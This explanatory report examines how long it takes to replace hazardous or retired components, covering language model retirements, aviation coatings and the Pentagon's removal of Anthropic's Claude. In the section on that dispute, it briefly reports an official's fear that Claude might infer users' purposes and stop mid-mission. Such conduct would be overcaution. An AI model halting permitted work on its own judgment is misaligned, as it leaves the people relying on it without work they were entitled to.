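# How long it takes to replace hazardous components in running AI systems when the safer replacements are not yet reliable

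## What does it mean to replace a hazardous component, and where does the time go?

Component replacement in artificial intelligence (AI) means taking a dangerous part out of a system that people already depend on and putting in a safer one. A hazardous component is one that causes harm or a serious risk of harm, or that an authority has ruled does so. Its replacement has to do the same job with less risk, but often the best available candidate cannot yet do that job reliably. Some replacements require editing only a few lines of code, while others, in older industries, have gone on for more than thirty years.

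Replacing a hazardous component starts with knowing which components a system has. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of an inventory for AI systems, known as a software bill of materials. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, describes this inventory as a map of a system's components and their dependencies, which shortens the response when a component turns out to be vulnerable. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists the inventory's seven groups of entries, which cover the inventory itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

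Sorted by what someone has to swap, the parts fall into five kinds:

- a model, such as a chatbot's language model that keeps giving dangerous medical advice;
- training data, such as a collection of web images in which researchers find photographs of child abuse;
- a file format or software library, such as Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code on the computer that opens a model file;
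- an input variable, such as a patient's race in a formula that estimates kidney function;
- a supplier, such as a software vendor that a government bars from its own networks, whether or not the vendor accepts the ruling.

Much of the measured evidence in AI comes from customers who have to switch language models because the companies that rent them out retire old versions on their own schedule. A retired model may not be hazardous, but the customer's engineers have the same job of finding, testing and integrating another model. The best descriptions of slow, heavily regulated replacement come from aviation.

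### When the new part fits the old slot

A drop-in replacement works without changes to the rest of the system. The US military constantly has to replace parts that nobody makes any more, and its costs show how much this matters. The Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) analysed 4,562 such cases. A "simple substitute", an existing item that meets every requirement and needs only minimal testing, cost $12,579 on average. A "complex substitute" cost $25,410. It has different specifications, so engineers must research and validate it, but the surrounding assembly stays the same. Redesigning the surrounding assembly cost $1.09 million on average, and $10.3 million when the redesign spread further through the system. Simple substitutes solved a third of the cases and redesigns only about 4%. The survey did not measure time, and cost is at best a rough guide to it.

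The same new language model can be a drop-in replacement in one application and require a rebuild in another. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched thousands of code changes on GitHub to the official retirement of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median change touched two files, and 93% of the changes only replaced the old model's name with the new one's. Sometimes that was not enough, because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted. The amount of work also depended heavily on what people had built around the model. Applications that only send it prompts needed a median of 6 added lines, while applications that had further trained the old model needed 693 lines across 14 files, because that training does not carry over.

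### What "not yet reliable" can mean

Even a swap of six lines may put a worse part in place, and "worse" has several senses.

A replacement may simply fail more often than the component it replaces. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested eleven candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product that the software company Verint sells to call centres. One candidate, Amazon's Nova Micro, gave correct answers about 9 percentage points less often than Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's own test questions.

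A replacement can also fail in new ways while doing better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test items 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not plausibly explain the shift. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the items and reliably better on 11.3%. Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models still make many mistakes, so the share that gets worse in routine work may well be smaller. A customer whose work resembles the items that got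 worse will still find the new version worse.

Some replacements do less than the component they replace. Two of the Verint candidates, both open models from OpenAI, could not keep to the output format the product needs, so the team dropped them before measuring anything else. No single model covered everything the old one had done, so the team chose one as the main replacement and a second for customers who need file processing. Aviation has the same problem. *An elaboration of key aspects of the authorisation process*, a 2014 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the European Chemicals Agency, notes that industry has found very few one-to-one replacements for any given substance, so it often takes several new materials to replace one old one.

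Finally, the replacement may be good enough before anyone can show it. Two more Verint candidates, Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3, scored slightly above the old model on the company's questions, but the margin of uncertainty ran from roughly 5 points worse to 6 points better. Casey and colleagues had written a rule that excluded models with a measurable decline, but they excluded these two because they could not be confident of an improvement, which is a stricter requirement. The choice between the two rules matters more when the old component is dangerous, because it stays in use while the team gathers proof.

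### The stages

Replacement has six stages: the decision, the search for a candidate, qualification, integration, rollout and remaining use. Qualification is the set of tests and reviews that a replacement must pass before it can be used. In aviation, as EASA explains, the organisation that wants to use a material checks it against a written specification. A public authority then decides whether the aircraft or component complies with the safety rules, which is called certification. Changing a part can reopen that decision, and the renewed approval is called recertification. Manufacturers then have to implement the change across thousands of suppliers and repair shops.

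Verint's procedure is an example of how to qualify a replacement language model. The team first removed models that failed the company's vetting for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. It then checked output format, compared correctness and refusals with those of the old model, timed the responses and looked for unwanted phrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more accurately than the old model, but the team rejected it because it was slower. Five of the eleven models were left. Having an old model made the work easier because it gave the team a standard of acceptable quality, which developers of a new product don't have.

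ADCR, a consortium of aerospace and defence firms that use chromate primers, gives the fullest account of how long the stages take. Chromate primers are anti-corrosion paints containing a carcinogenic form of chromium. The table lists ADCR's estimates beside the stages. What ADCR calls "certification" and "industrialisation" correspond roughly to integration and rollout.

| Stage | What people do | Time for chromate-free primers, according to ADCR |
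|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rule that the part must go, find every place that uses it, write down what a replacement must do | At least 6 months for the first requirements |
| Candidate | Find or build a possible replacement | 2 to 5 years |
| Qualification | Test it in general, then on each component | More than 15 years in the hardest cases |
| Integration and rollout | Fit it into the surrounding system, obtain approvals, convert factories and repair shops | 6 to 10 years together |
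| Remaining use | Keep using the old part where the new one has not arrived | No estimate for this stage |

ADCR had a reason to give long figures, because it was asking the British authorities to let the use of these primers continue. EASA gives shorter figures for aircraft materials in general, with three to five years for the early steps when the requirements are difficult, and six months to several years for certification. But the history of the primers gives the longer figures some support, since firms have looked for substitutes for more than thirty years and some uses still lack one. The authorities granted the request, and *Authorisation Decision* (Casale, 2026) allowed two companies to keep making the primers in Britain until January 2038, provided they better protect their workers from the dust.

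Approval for one use does not carry over to another. According to ADCR, a coating approved for a component on one aircraft cannot be used on a seemingly identical component on another until engineers have reviewed and validated it there too. Software firms face a milder version of this problem. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and when a model is retired, every product built on it needs a replacement model.

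### Three end dates

A replacement may be considered complete when a working replacement exists, when the main system has changed over, or when the last copy of the old part is gone. These dates can be decades apart.

Even the first date, when an alternative becomes available, is open to argument. EASA counts an alternative to a hazardous substance as available only once it has passed the full approval process, so a coating that has only performed well in the laboratory does not qualify. The other two dates often have separate deadlines. For halon, a fire-suppressing gas that damages the ozone layer, ICCAIA's *Aircraft Fire Suppression* (2025), a paper by the aerospace industry's international council, gives 2024 as the cut-off in the cargo holds of newly designed aircraft types and 2040 as the European Union's end date for existing fleets. The industry missed the 2024 cut-off and wants a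 later one. Long service lives widen the gap further. Airbus built its A300 and A310 family from 1972 to 2007, and EASA expected some of those aircraft to fly until about 2030.

With rented language models, the old model can disappear before customers replace it, because the provider can switch it off everywhere at once. In Kim's data, the median code change came 39 days after the shutdown. Not all of those applications were broken in the meantime, since some providers shut models down gradually and some applications were not in active use.

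### A simple model of repeated attempts

The search and the tests repeat until something passes, and that repetition can dominate the schedule. Suppose that each candidate passes qualification with probability *q*, and that the result for one candidate has no bearing on the next. The average number of attempts is then 1/*q*, which gives

expected time = decision + (candidate + test) / *q* + integration and rollout

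In a hypothetical case, the decision takes 2 weeks, finding and testing each candidate takes 10, and integration and rollout take 16. If every candidate passes (*q* = 1), the replacement takes 2 + 10 + 16 = 28 weeks. If one in four passes (*q* = 0.25), it takes 2 + 40 + 16 = 58 weeks on average. In the second case, halving the time for integration and rollout would save 8 weeks, while raising the pass rate from a quarter to a half would save 20. The formula counts time only until the second end date, when the main system has changed over, so it excludes any remaining use of the old component.

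Project lengths also vary widely around the 58-week average. A quarter of such projects would finish within 28 weeks, about a third would take more than 58, and one in ten would take more than 98.

Real projects differ from the model in ways that mostly lengthen the wait. One is that attempts are seldom independent. EASA mentions technically difficult areas in which firms tested over 100 formulations without success. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of working, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion, so the candidates must have shared some obstacle. ICCAIA gives an example from the search for halon replacements, in which three different chemicals failed the same exploding-aerosol-can test because each raised the pressure in the compartment.

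When candidates share an obstacle, using their average pass rate can also underestimate the expected time. A team might not know whether its problem is easy (*q* = 1) or hard (*q* = 0.1) and think the two equally likely. Putting the average pass rate of 0.55 into the formula gives about 36 weeks, but the correct expectation is 73 weeks, the average of 28 for the easy problem and 118 for the hard one. If the first attempt fails, the team knows the problem is hard and can expect to need ten more attempts. If there is any chance that no candidate can ever pass, the expected time is infinite, so the team needs to set a date for trying something else. Failures sometimes help the team fix a candidate. One Verint candidate, Qwen3-32B, broke the output format until the team added examples of the correct format to its prompt.

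Tests change during the search for a replacement. The standard for cargo-hold fire suppression had four fire scenarios, and ICCAIA reports the addition of a fifth that includes lithium-ion batteries, so a system that passed the first four must now pass another test. ADCR also describes requirements that grow as testing produces unexpected results.

Testing candidates in parallel shortens the expected time, and Verint tested its eleven this way. If eleven independent candidates each have a one-in-four chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in the first round is 96%, and the expected time falls from 58 weeks to not much more than 28. This requires eleven sets of tests, which is practical when the candidates are finished models that anyone can rent. It is far harder when somebody has to invent each candidate first, and EASA found that some chemical firms decline to do so for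 a customer as small and demanding as aviation.

The formula also assumes that a part which passes its tests will survive integration. ADCR warns that failures can surface at a late stage and send the work back to the beginning. To allow for this, split the last 16 weeks into 8 for integration and 8 for rollout, and let *s* be the probability that a qualified part gets through integration:

expected time = decision + [(candidate + test) / *q* + integration] / *s* + rollout

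With *q* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.5, the 58 weeks become 106.

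## How long does it take to change the language model inside running software?

Developers usually replace a retired language model only after its provider has shut it down. In Kim's study of public code, the first large measurement of such delays, the median replacement came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the provider announced it. Most replacements took only a few lines of code, so programming accounts for little of the delay.

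Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date and a short description. Kim looked for descriptions that contained the name of a retired model and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

Kim could use a commit only if it matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and the developer was moving away from the retired model. In a third of the candidates, the developer was adopting that model instead, for instance by replacing Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google later retired. After these exclusions, 5,139 commits remained, 3,933 of them about models that had already shut down.

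Keyword matching is crude, so two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits, taking 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown date for each provider. They agreed that only 62% were real migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of models or documentation. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after, which made developers seem to migrate earlier than they did. In the raw data, 72% of matched commits came after the shutdown date. When Kim weighted each group by its share of real migrations, the estimate rose to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79 to 84%.

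This data doesn't include companies' private systems, some of which may be better maintained. Among public projects, the share of late commits was about the same regardless of popularity, at 72% in projects with no stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and 74% in projects with 100 or more.

### How late, and how broken

The two researchers labelled 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. These labels don't fully support Kim's summary, which describes late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations fixed something that had visibly broken. The true share may be higher, because breakage was most common among Anthropic's customers, who made about half of the commits in the timing analysis, but the sample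 gave the three providers equal weight.

Only 9% of late fixes arrived within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months, so the typical late project waited nearly three months. The 39-day median is shorter because it includes developers who switched in time. These figures exclude projects that never switched.

Some developers didn't know their program had failed. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the program had caught the error from the missing model and shown users something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. This kind of failure can do more harm than a crash, because people keep relying on answers that no model produced.

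Developers often switched late even when they had tools or experience that should have made switching easier. Among projects that already sent their requests through a software layer designed to make models interchangeable, 70% of migrations were late. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and later on, though the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22. AI coding assistants appear as co-authors on 43% of the matched commits, so many of these developers had fast help with the code.

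The most likely explanation is that developers didn't know about the retirement or didn't treat it as urgent, which would mean much of the delay occurred in the decision stage. Kim found several developers who learned of a retirement from an error message. Providers send warnings to the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor who has since left. Commit dates can't show whether this explanation is right, because they record when a developer finished the work but not when it began.

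### How much a longer notice period helps

Developers were late less often when the notice period was long, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. After notices of 60 to 114 days, between 79% and 98% of migrations were late, depending on the model. After notices of about six months the range was 59% to 97%. Only one retirement came with a full year's notice, that of OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, and there the late share was about 14%. (These shares for single retirements are raw figures, without the reweighting.)

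Kim fitted a curve to the individual commits, in which

odds of a late migration ∝ (notice period)^−1.52

or an exponent of −1.36 after reweighting. Doubling the notice period would then cut the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65%. Claude 3 Haiku had 60 days' notice and 86% of its migrations were late, which is odds of about 6 to 1. Starting from there, the raw curve gives 54% late for a notice of 180 days and 28% for a year. The six-month retirements did worse than that and the one-year retirement did better, so the curve is a poor guide to any single case.

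The curve also looks more precise than it is. All the commits from one retirement share the same notice period, so thousands of commits amount to only 13 independent cases. Across those 13, the correlation between notice and lateness is −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The Assistants API strongly influences this result. Among the eleven other retirements for which Kim lists both figures, the correlation is only about −0.3. Moving off the Assistants API also required rewriting code instead of just changing a model name, which may have led developers to plan ahead regardless of the notice period.

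The effect of notice is also hard to separate from the effect of the provider, because Anthropic gave the short notices in the data and OpenAI gave the long ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3. That case could have helped separate the two effects, but Kim reports no result for it.

Google's retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash adds to the doubt. Kim left it out of the main analysis because the announcement date was missing, and assumed a year's notice in a side calculation. But Google's release notes show that it announced the shutdown on 18 February 2026 for 1 June, 103 days later. The raw late share was 47%, compared with 98% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 114 days' notice. Some of that gap may come from false matches, which were most common in the Google data. Google had also published an earliest possible shutdown date when it released the model,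 so customers who noticed it had longer to prepare. In the week after Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down, developers made 1.3 times as many fixes as in a normal week, compared with 25 times as many in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns.

A longer notice period probably prevents some outages, though it is unclear how many. Six months was not enough for most of the developers in this data.

### What developers have to change

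In 94% of migrations, the developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into the code instead of a settings file. The name was usually in one file, but in about a quarter of cases they had to change it in three or more. For the rest of the work, Kim's medians for agents and retrieval systems fall between those for prompt-only and fine-tuned applications.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
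|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent: the model operates other software | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval: the program looks up documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned: the customer has trained the model further | 2% | 14 | 693 |

An agent depends on the exact format of the model's tool requests, so a new model can break the connection to every tool. Retrieval systems often store documents as lists of numbers computed by a particular model, and a different model may compute incompatible ones. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of Google's announcements, includes a case from November 2026 in which Google's old and new models for this purpose used the same numerical scheme, so customers didn't have to process their documents again.

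Fine-tuned applications take the most work to migrate because fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, or weights. The customer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces it. Those adjustments only work with the original weights. A new base model has different ones, so the customer has to find the old examples, check that they still suit the task, train again and test the result. Little of this work involves changing code, so the 693 lines may understate it. However, the figure comes from only 62 migrations. In the smaller set that the two researchers had confirmed, agent, retrieval and fine-tuned applications all fell between 224 and 411 lines, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact differences.

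Some customers can't retrain. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new training jobs on its self-service platform. A customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose base model shuts down eight days later, will have to get the same behaviour from a newer model through prompts or find another supplier. Microsoft, which rents out many of the same models, gives these customers more time. Under its May 2026 schedule, one version of GPT-4o retired in March 2026, but customers who had fine-tuned that version can keep using theirs until October 2027.

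Very few of the developers in Kim's data seem to have tested the new model. Only 4.5% of commit messages mention an evaluation or a test suite, and 11% of the commits add a line of code that checks the output. The 158 days are therefore mostly the time it takes to replace a model without first testing whether the new one is fit for use.

### A migration with tests

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a company that did test. Tursio sells software that turns questions in ordinary English into database searches, and each question triggers 33 calls to language models on average. It built the product on a version of GPT-4 in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. Before the first model had shut down, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5-preview too. GPT-4.5-preview shut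 down 38 days after the first model, and Tursio had to move again, to GPT-4.1.

Tursio's software had passed all of its tests with the old model. With the same prompts, it passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 didn't sort by date when a user asked how something had changed "over time". Both newer models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview also produced output in the wrong format, which the rest of the software couldn't read. The old prompts had relied on the model to infer what Tursio meant, and GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally.

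The team's procedure has five steps:

1. Run a fixed set of questions on the new model and note which tasks fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide for the new model as a reference while rewriting.
4. Run the questions again, and go back to step 2 until every task passes.
5. Run the product's existing tests, which cover customers' current work. If any fail, add similar questions to the fixed set and start again.

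The fixed set has 110 questions, which the team derived from hundreds of real workloads and sorted into easy, moderate and hard. The hard group includes cases that had failed during earlier model changes. The team had to check the questions by hand, and writing good ones took time because it required knowing the customer's data. The new prompts state what the old ones left implicit. An instruction of a few short sentences became a list of formatting rules with worked examples, and some prompts grew to a page. With the new prompts, the software passed every test on GPT-4.1.

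Tripathi and colleagues report that their first migration took a couple of months and that the procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own work, and it doesn't break the time down by step. Some of the saving may come from practice, or from prompts that were already explicit by the second migration. Still, the report is consistent with the idea that much of the first migration goes into building tests that the team can reuse.

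Other teams may need less rewriting. At Verint, Casey and colleagues tried several ways of adapting their prompt to one of the new models, and none was clearly better than the original. But Verint has to change models roughly every 12 months. If all of its dozen or more products depended on the same model and each took two weeks to switch, one team switching them one at a time would need about half a year.

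### How much notice providers give

Two weeks of work fits within any of the usual notice periods, but a couple of months would use up all of the shortest one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish minimum notice periods, as does Amazon's cloud business, in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, for models it has launched since 7 September 2026. Google's *Gemini deprecations* instead lists the earliest date on which each model might be retired.

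| Provider | Usual minimum notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; less for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None listed |
| Google | An "earliest possible" date, with the exact date to follow | None listed |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 30 days for previews; less for security or compliance |
| AWS | 6 months for most models | 45 days for others |

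Several providers also indicate earlier when a model may be retired. Anthropic publishes a date before which it won't retire a model, usually a year after release. Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, but names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date. It says a replacement chosen earlier might be out of date by the time customers needed it. Its customers therefore know for more than a year that they will have to switch models, and have about three months to test the replacement.

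On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half of what OpenAI's own rule requires for generally available models, and its published schedule gives no reason. One developer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The rule doesn't cover OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, from which the company withdrew GPT-4o on 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026).

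Google has moved even faster. It gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in early 2026. In October it replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, a full release, eight weeks after launching it. On 18 September, Google said it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. On 2 November, it gave customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29 days' notice, according to Releasebot.

These retirements had little to do with danger. Anthropic says that it retires models to make room for new ones, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from August 2026, attributes some retirements to declining use. A provider that found a model hazardous could act much faster, since OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to shorten the notice. In August OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such a case, but its November rules do not include that sentence. Customers who take five months to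 adapt to an ordinary retirement would then have to switch models within weeks or days, or go without.

Google now avoids many of these outages by sending requests for a retired model to a newer one. The old model goes out of use on the chosen day even if customers do nothing, which is an advantage if the model is hazardous. But the application then runs on a replacement that nobody has tested in it. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came with changes that can break existing code, such as the removal of some settings. Microsoft also upgrades many customers automatically, but lets them opt out in advance. If they do, their application stops working on the day the old model retires.

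## How long does it take to remove a banned supplier from government systems?

The US Department of Defense needed about seven months to stop using Claude, the language model made by the AI company Anthropic, after the government banned the company in February 2026. The original limit was six months. A law passed in March 2020 started a larger removal, of Huawei and ZTE equipment from US telecom networks. Six years later, carriers had finished fewer than half of the projects.

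In both cases the government ruled that a supplier was a security risk, and the supplier disputes the ruling. But technicians can install another language model in minutes, while a new antenna has to be shipped and carried up a tower. Installation therefore took up almost none of the Pentagon's seven months.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied planning either use but demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026).

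Both sides also raised concerns about reliability. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some uses are beyond what today's technology can do safely. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who led the negotiations, feared that Claude might infer what its users were doing and stop mid-mission.

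A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one, MeriTalk reports. The courts were applying different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person", and the judges there did not require hostile intent.

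Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). So whether Claude was a hazardous component is still contested, but the removal is worth following because its start, deadlines and announced end are all public.

### From the order to the last day

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon six months, until 27 August. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military used Claude in that war.

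People in the field expected a slow replacement. The day before the order, sources told Defense One that the military might wait three months or longer for an equally powerful model on its classified networks, and that replacing the capability could take 12 months or longer. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in an article carried by Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

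The Pentagon began testing rival models three days after the ban. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) describes a trial in which 25 heavy AI users from five regional commands tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. The models answered the same prompts differently, and adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results. The official who described the trial gave no scores. Such a trial can show which model experienced users prefer, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. It also ran on a separate platform from the Maven Smart System, which the military was using for its operations against Iran, so it could not show how well a model would work in Maven.

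On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90% complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the original deadline, an official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

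Seven months is well short of the 12 to 18 that Saunders expected, but the two figures measure different things. The October statement gives a date by which the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It doesn't show that another model was doing all of Claude's work by then, or doing it as well. In March an official told Reuters that staff were already searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of using Claude. An organisation can meet a removal deadline by going without a replacement, but its work then becomes slower.

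The ban also allowed exceptions. In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reserved for herself the power to exempt critical work for which "no viable alternative exists". CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that applicants needed a plan to limit the risk. In August the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was still making "experimental" use of Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in computer networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A former official said that giving it up would have amounted to unilateral disarmament. The October statement is too short to show whether that use has also ended.

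### When did Claude leave Maven?

Claude was hardest to replace in Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and to identify possible targets. Accounts conflict on when Claude was replaced there.

In August, officials said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven and that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Claude had moved to other models. In September, Michael said that Maven had moved "months ago", but he put overall progress at about 90%. Several people then told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the days just before the October statement, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They described Claude as embedded in Maven, but the BBC didn't report exactly when anyone last used it there.

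Overall progress can't have fallen from nearly 100% to 90%, so the officials were probably counting different things. The August figure was a share of systems, but Michael didn't say what his 90% was a share of. A similar explanation may apply to Maven. The armed services didn't all stop using Claude there at the same time, since a Marine Corps colonel told Janes in March that the Marines would not be using it in Maven. Palantir could also have moved its own software to another model while some analysts kept giving Maven's data to Claude.

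Neither account is easy to check. Michael was defending a ban that the government was also defending in court. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included former officials and contractors, who may not have seen the current systems. If Michael is right, Maven switched in less than five months. If the BBC's sources meant that Claude was still running inside Maven, the switch took about seven.

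### Passing on the order

Much of the time had passed before many contractors received instructions. The memo dates in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) show how slowly the order moved down through the Air Force.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announce the ban |
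| 6 March | 7 | Davies sets a deadline of 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | Davies issues a second memo, which moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors |
| 1 September | 186 | The laboratory's deadline for contractors |
| 29 September | 214 | The Pentagon's final deadline |

The second memo was almost identical to the first, but it restarted the 180 days. The Air Force then took seven weeks to produce an order of less than a page. By the time the laboratory sent its July letter, 132 of the 214 days had passed, though some contractors had apparently heard earlier. The letter gave contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products and another month to remove them.

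Finding every use was difficult because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor may use a program without knowing that it sends requests to Claude. The Pentagon had the same problem with its own systems, and was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic shortly before the ban. The G7 cybersecurity agencies agreed on a type of inventory that would have helped, but they published it in May, more than two months after the order.

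### Security accreditation

Before a model can run on a military network, officials have to accredit it, meaning they approve it for information of a given sensitivity. Anthropic was the first AI company to get this accreditation for classified networks, in late 2024. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the military's cloud computing. Google, OpenAI and xAI relied mainly on other clouds.

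GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site for unclassified work, shows how long it can take to add a new supplier. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow soon. They arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for sensitive information that isn't classified. Accreditation may account for only part of the nine months, because the Pentagon also had to agree terms with the companies and connect their products.

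New versions of an approved model can arrive much faster. In August a Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. The official was responding to critics who called the Pentagon slow, and didn't describe any testing. Still, the gap between four days and nine months suggests that much of the wait comes from approving the supplier and its cloud, and that a customer can save time by having a second supplier accredited before it needs one.

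Michael similarly called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected the ban to have little effect on its business because none of its work depends on just one language model. But having several accredited models doesn't guarantee a prompt switch. In ordinary software, most of the developers who already had a layer for swapping models were still late to replace a retired one.

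### Prompts, data and habits

Two people familiar with the work told Reuters that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

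Defense One's sources said that operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, check that the new models worked as expected, and find new ways of sharing data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely. Sharing data with the agencies depended on organisations outside the Pentagon's control.

Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check, but they had to learn the new models' mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she expects a somewhat higher risk of it just after a switch. Users may keep checking for Claude's typical errors while the new model makes different ones. If so, a replacement that is equally accurate on average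 can still be more dangerous until its users have retrained.

Opinions of the replacements differed. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Neither offered measurements, but both could be right because the models had improved in the meantime.

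### Reasons to wait

Some people delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows, which would have meant more work to remove it later. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

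It was reasonable for contractors to wait before complying. In August, about a month after demanding that its contractors remove all Anthropic products, the Air Force told them to stand by and warned that the instruction could change again depending on the court cases. The Pentagon called the pause temporary and the ban absolute, but a firm that had rushed to comply had spent money on work that was not required for the moment.

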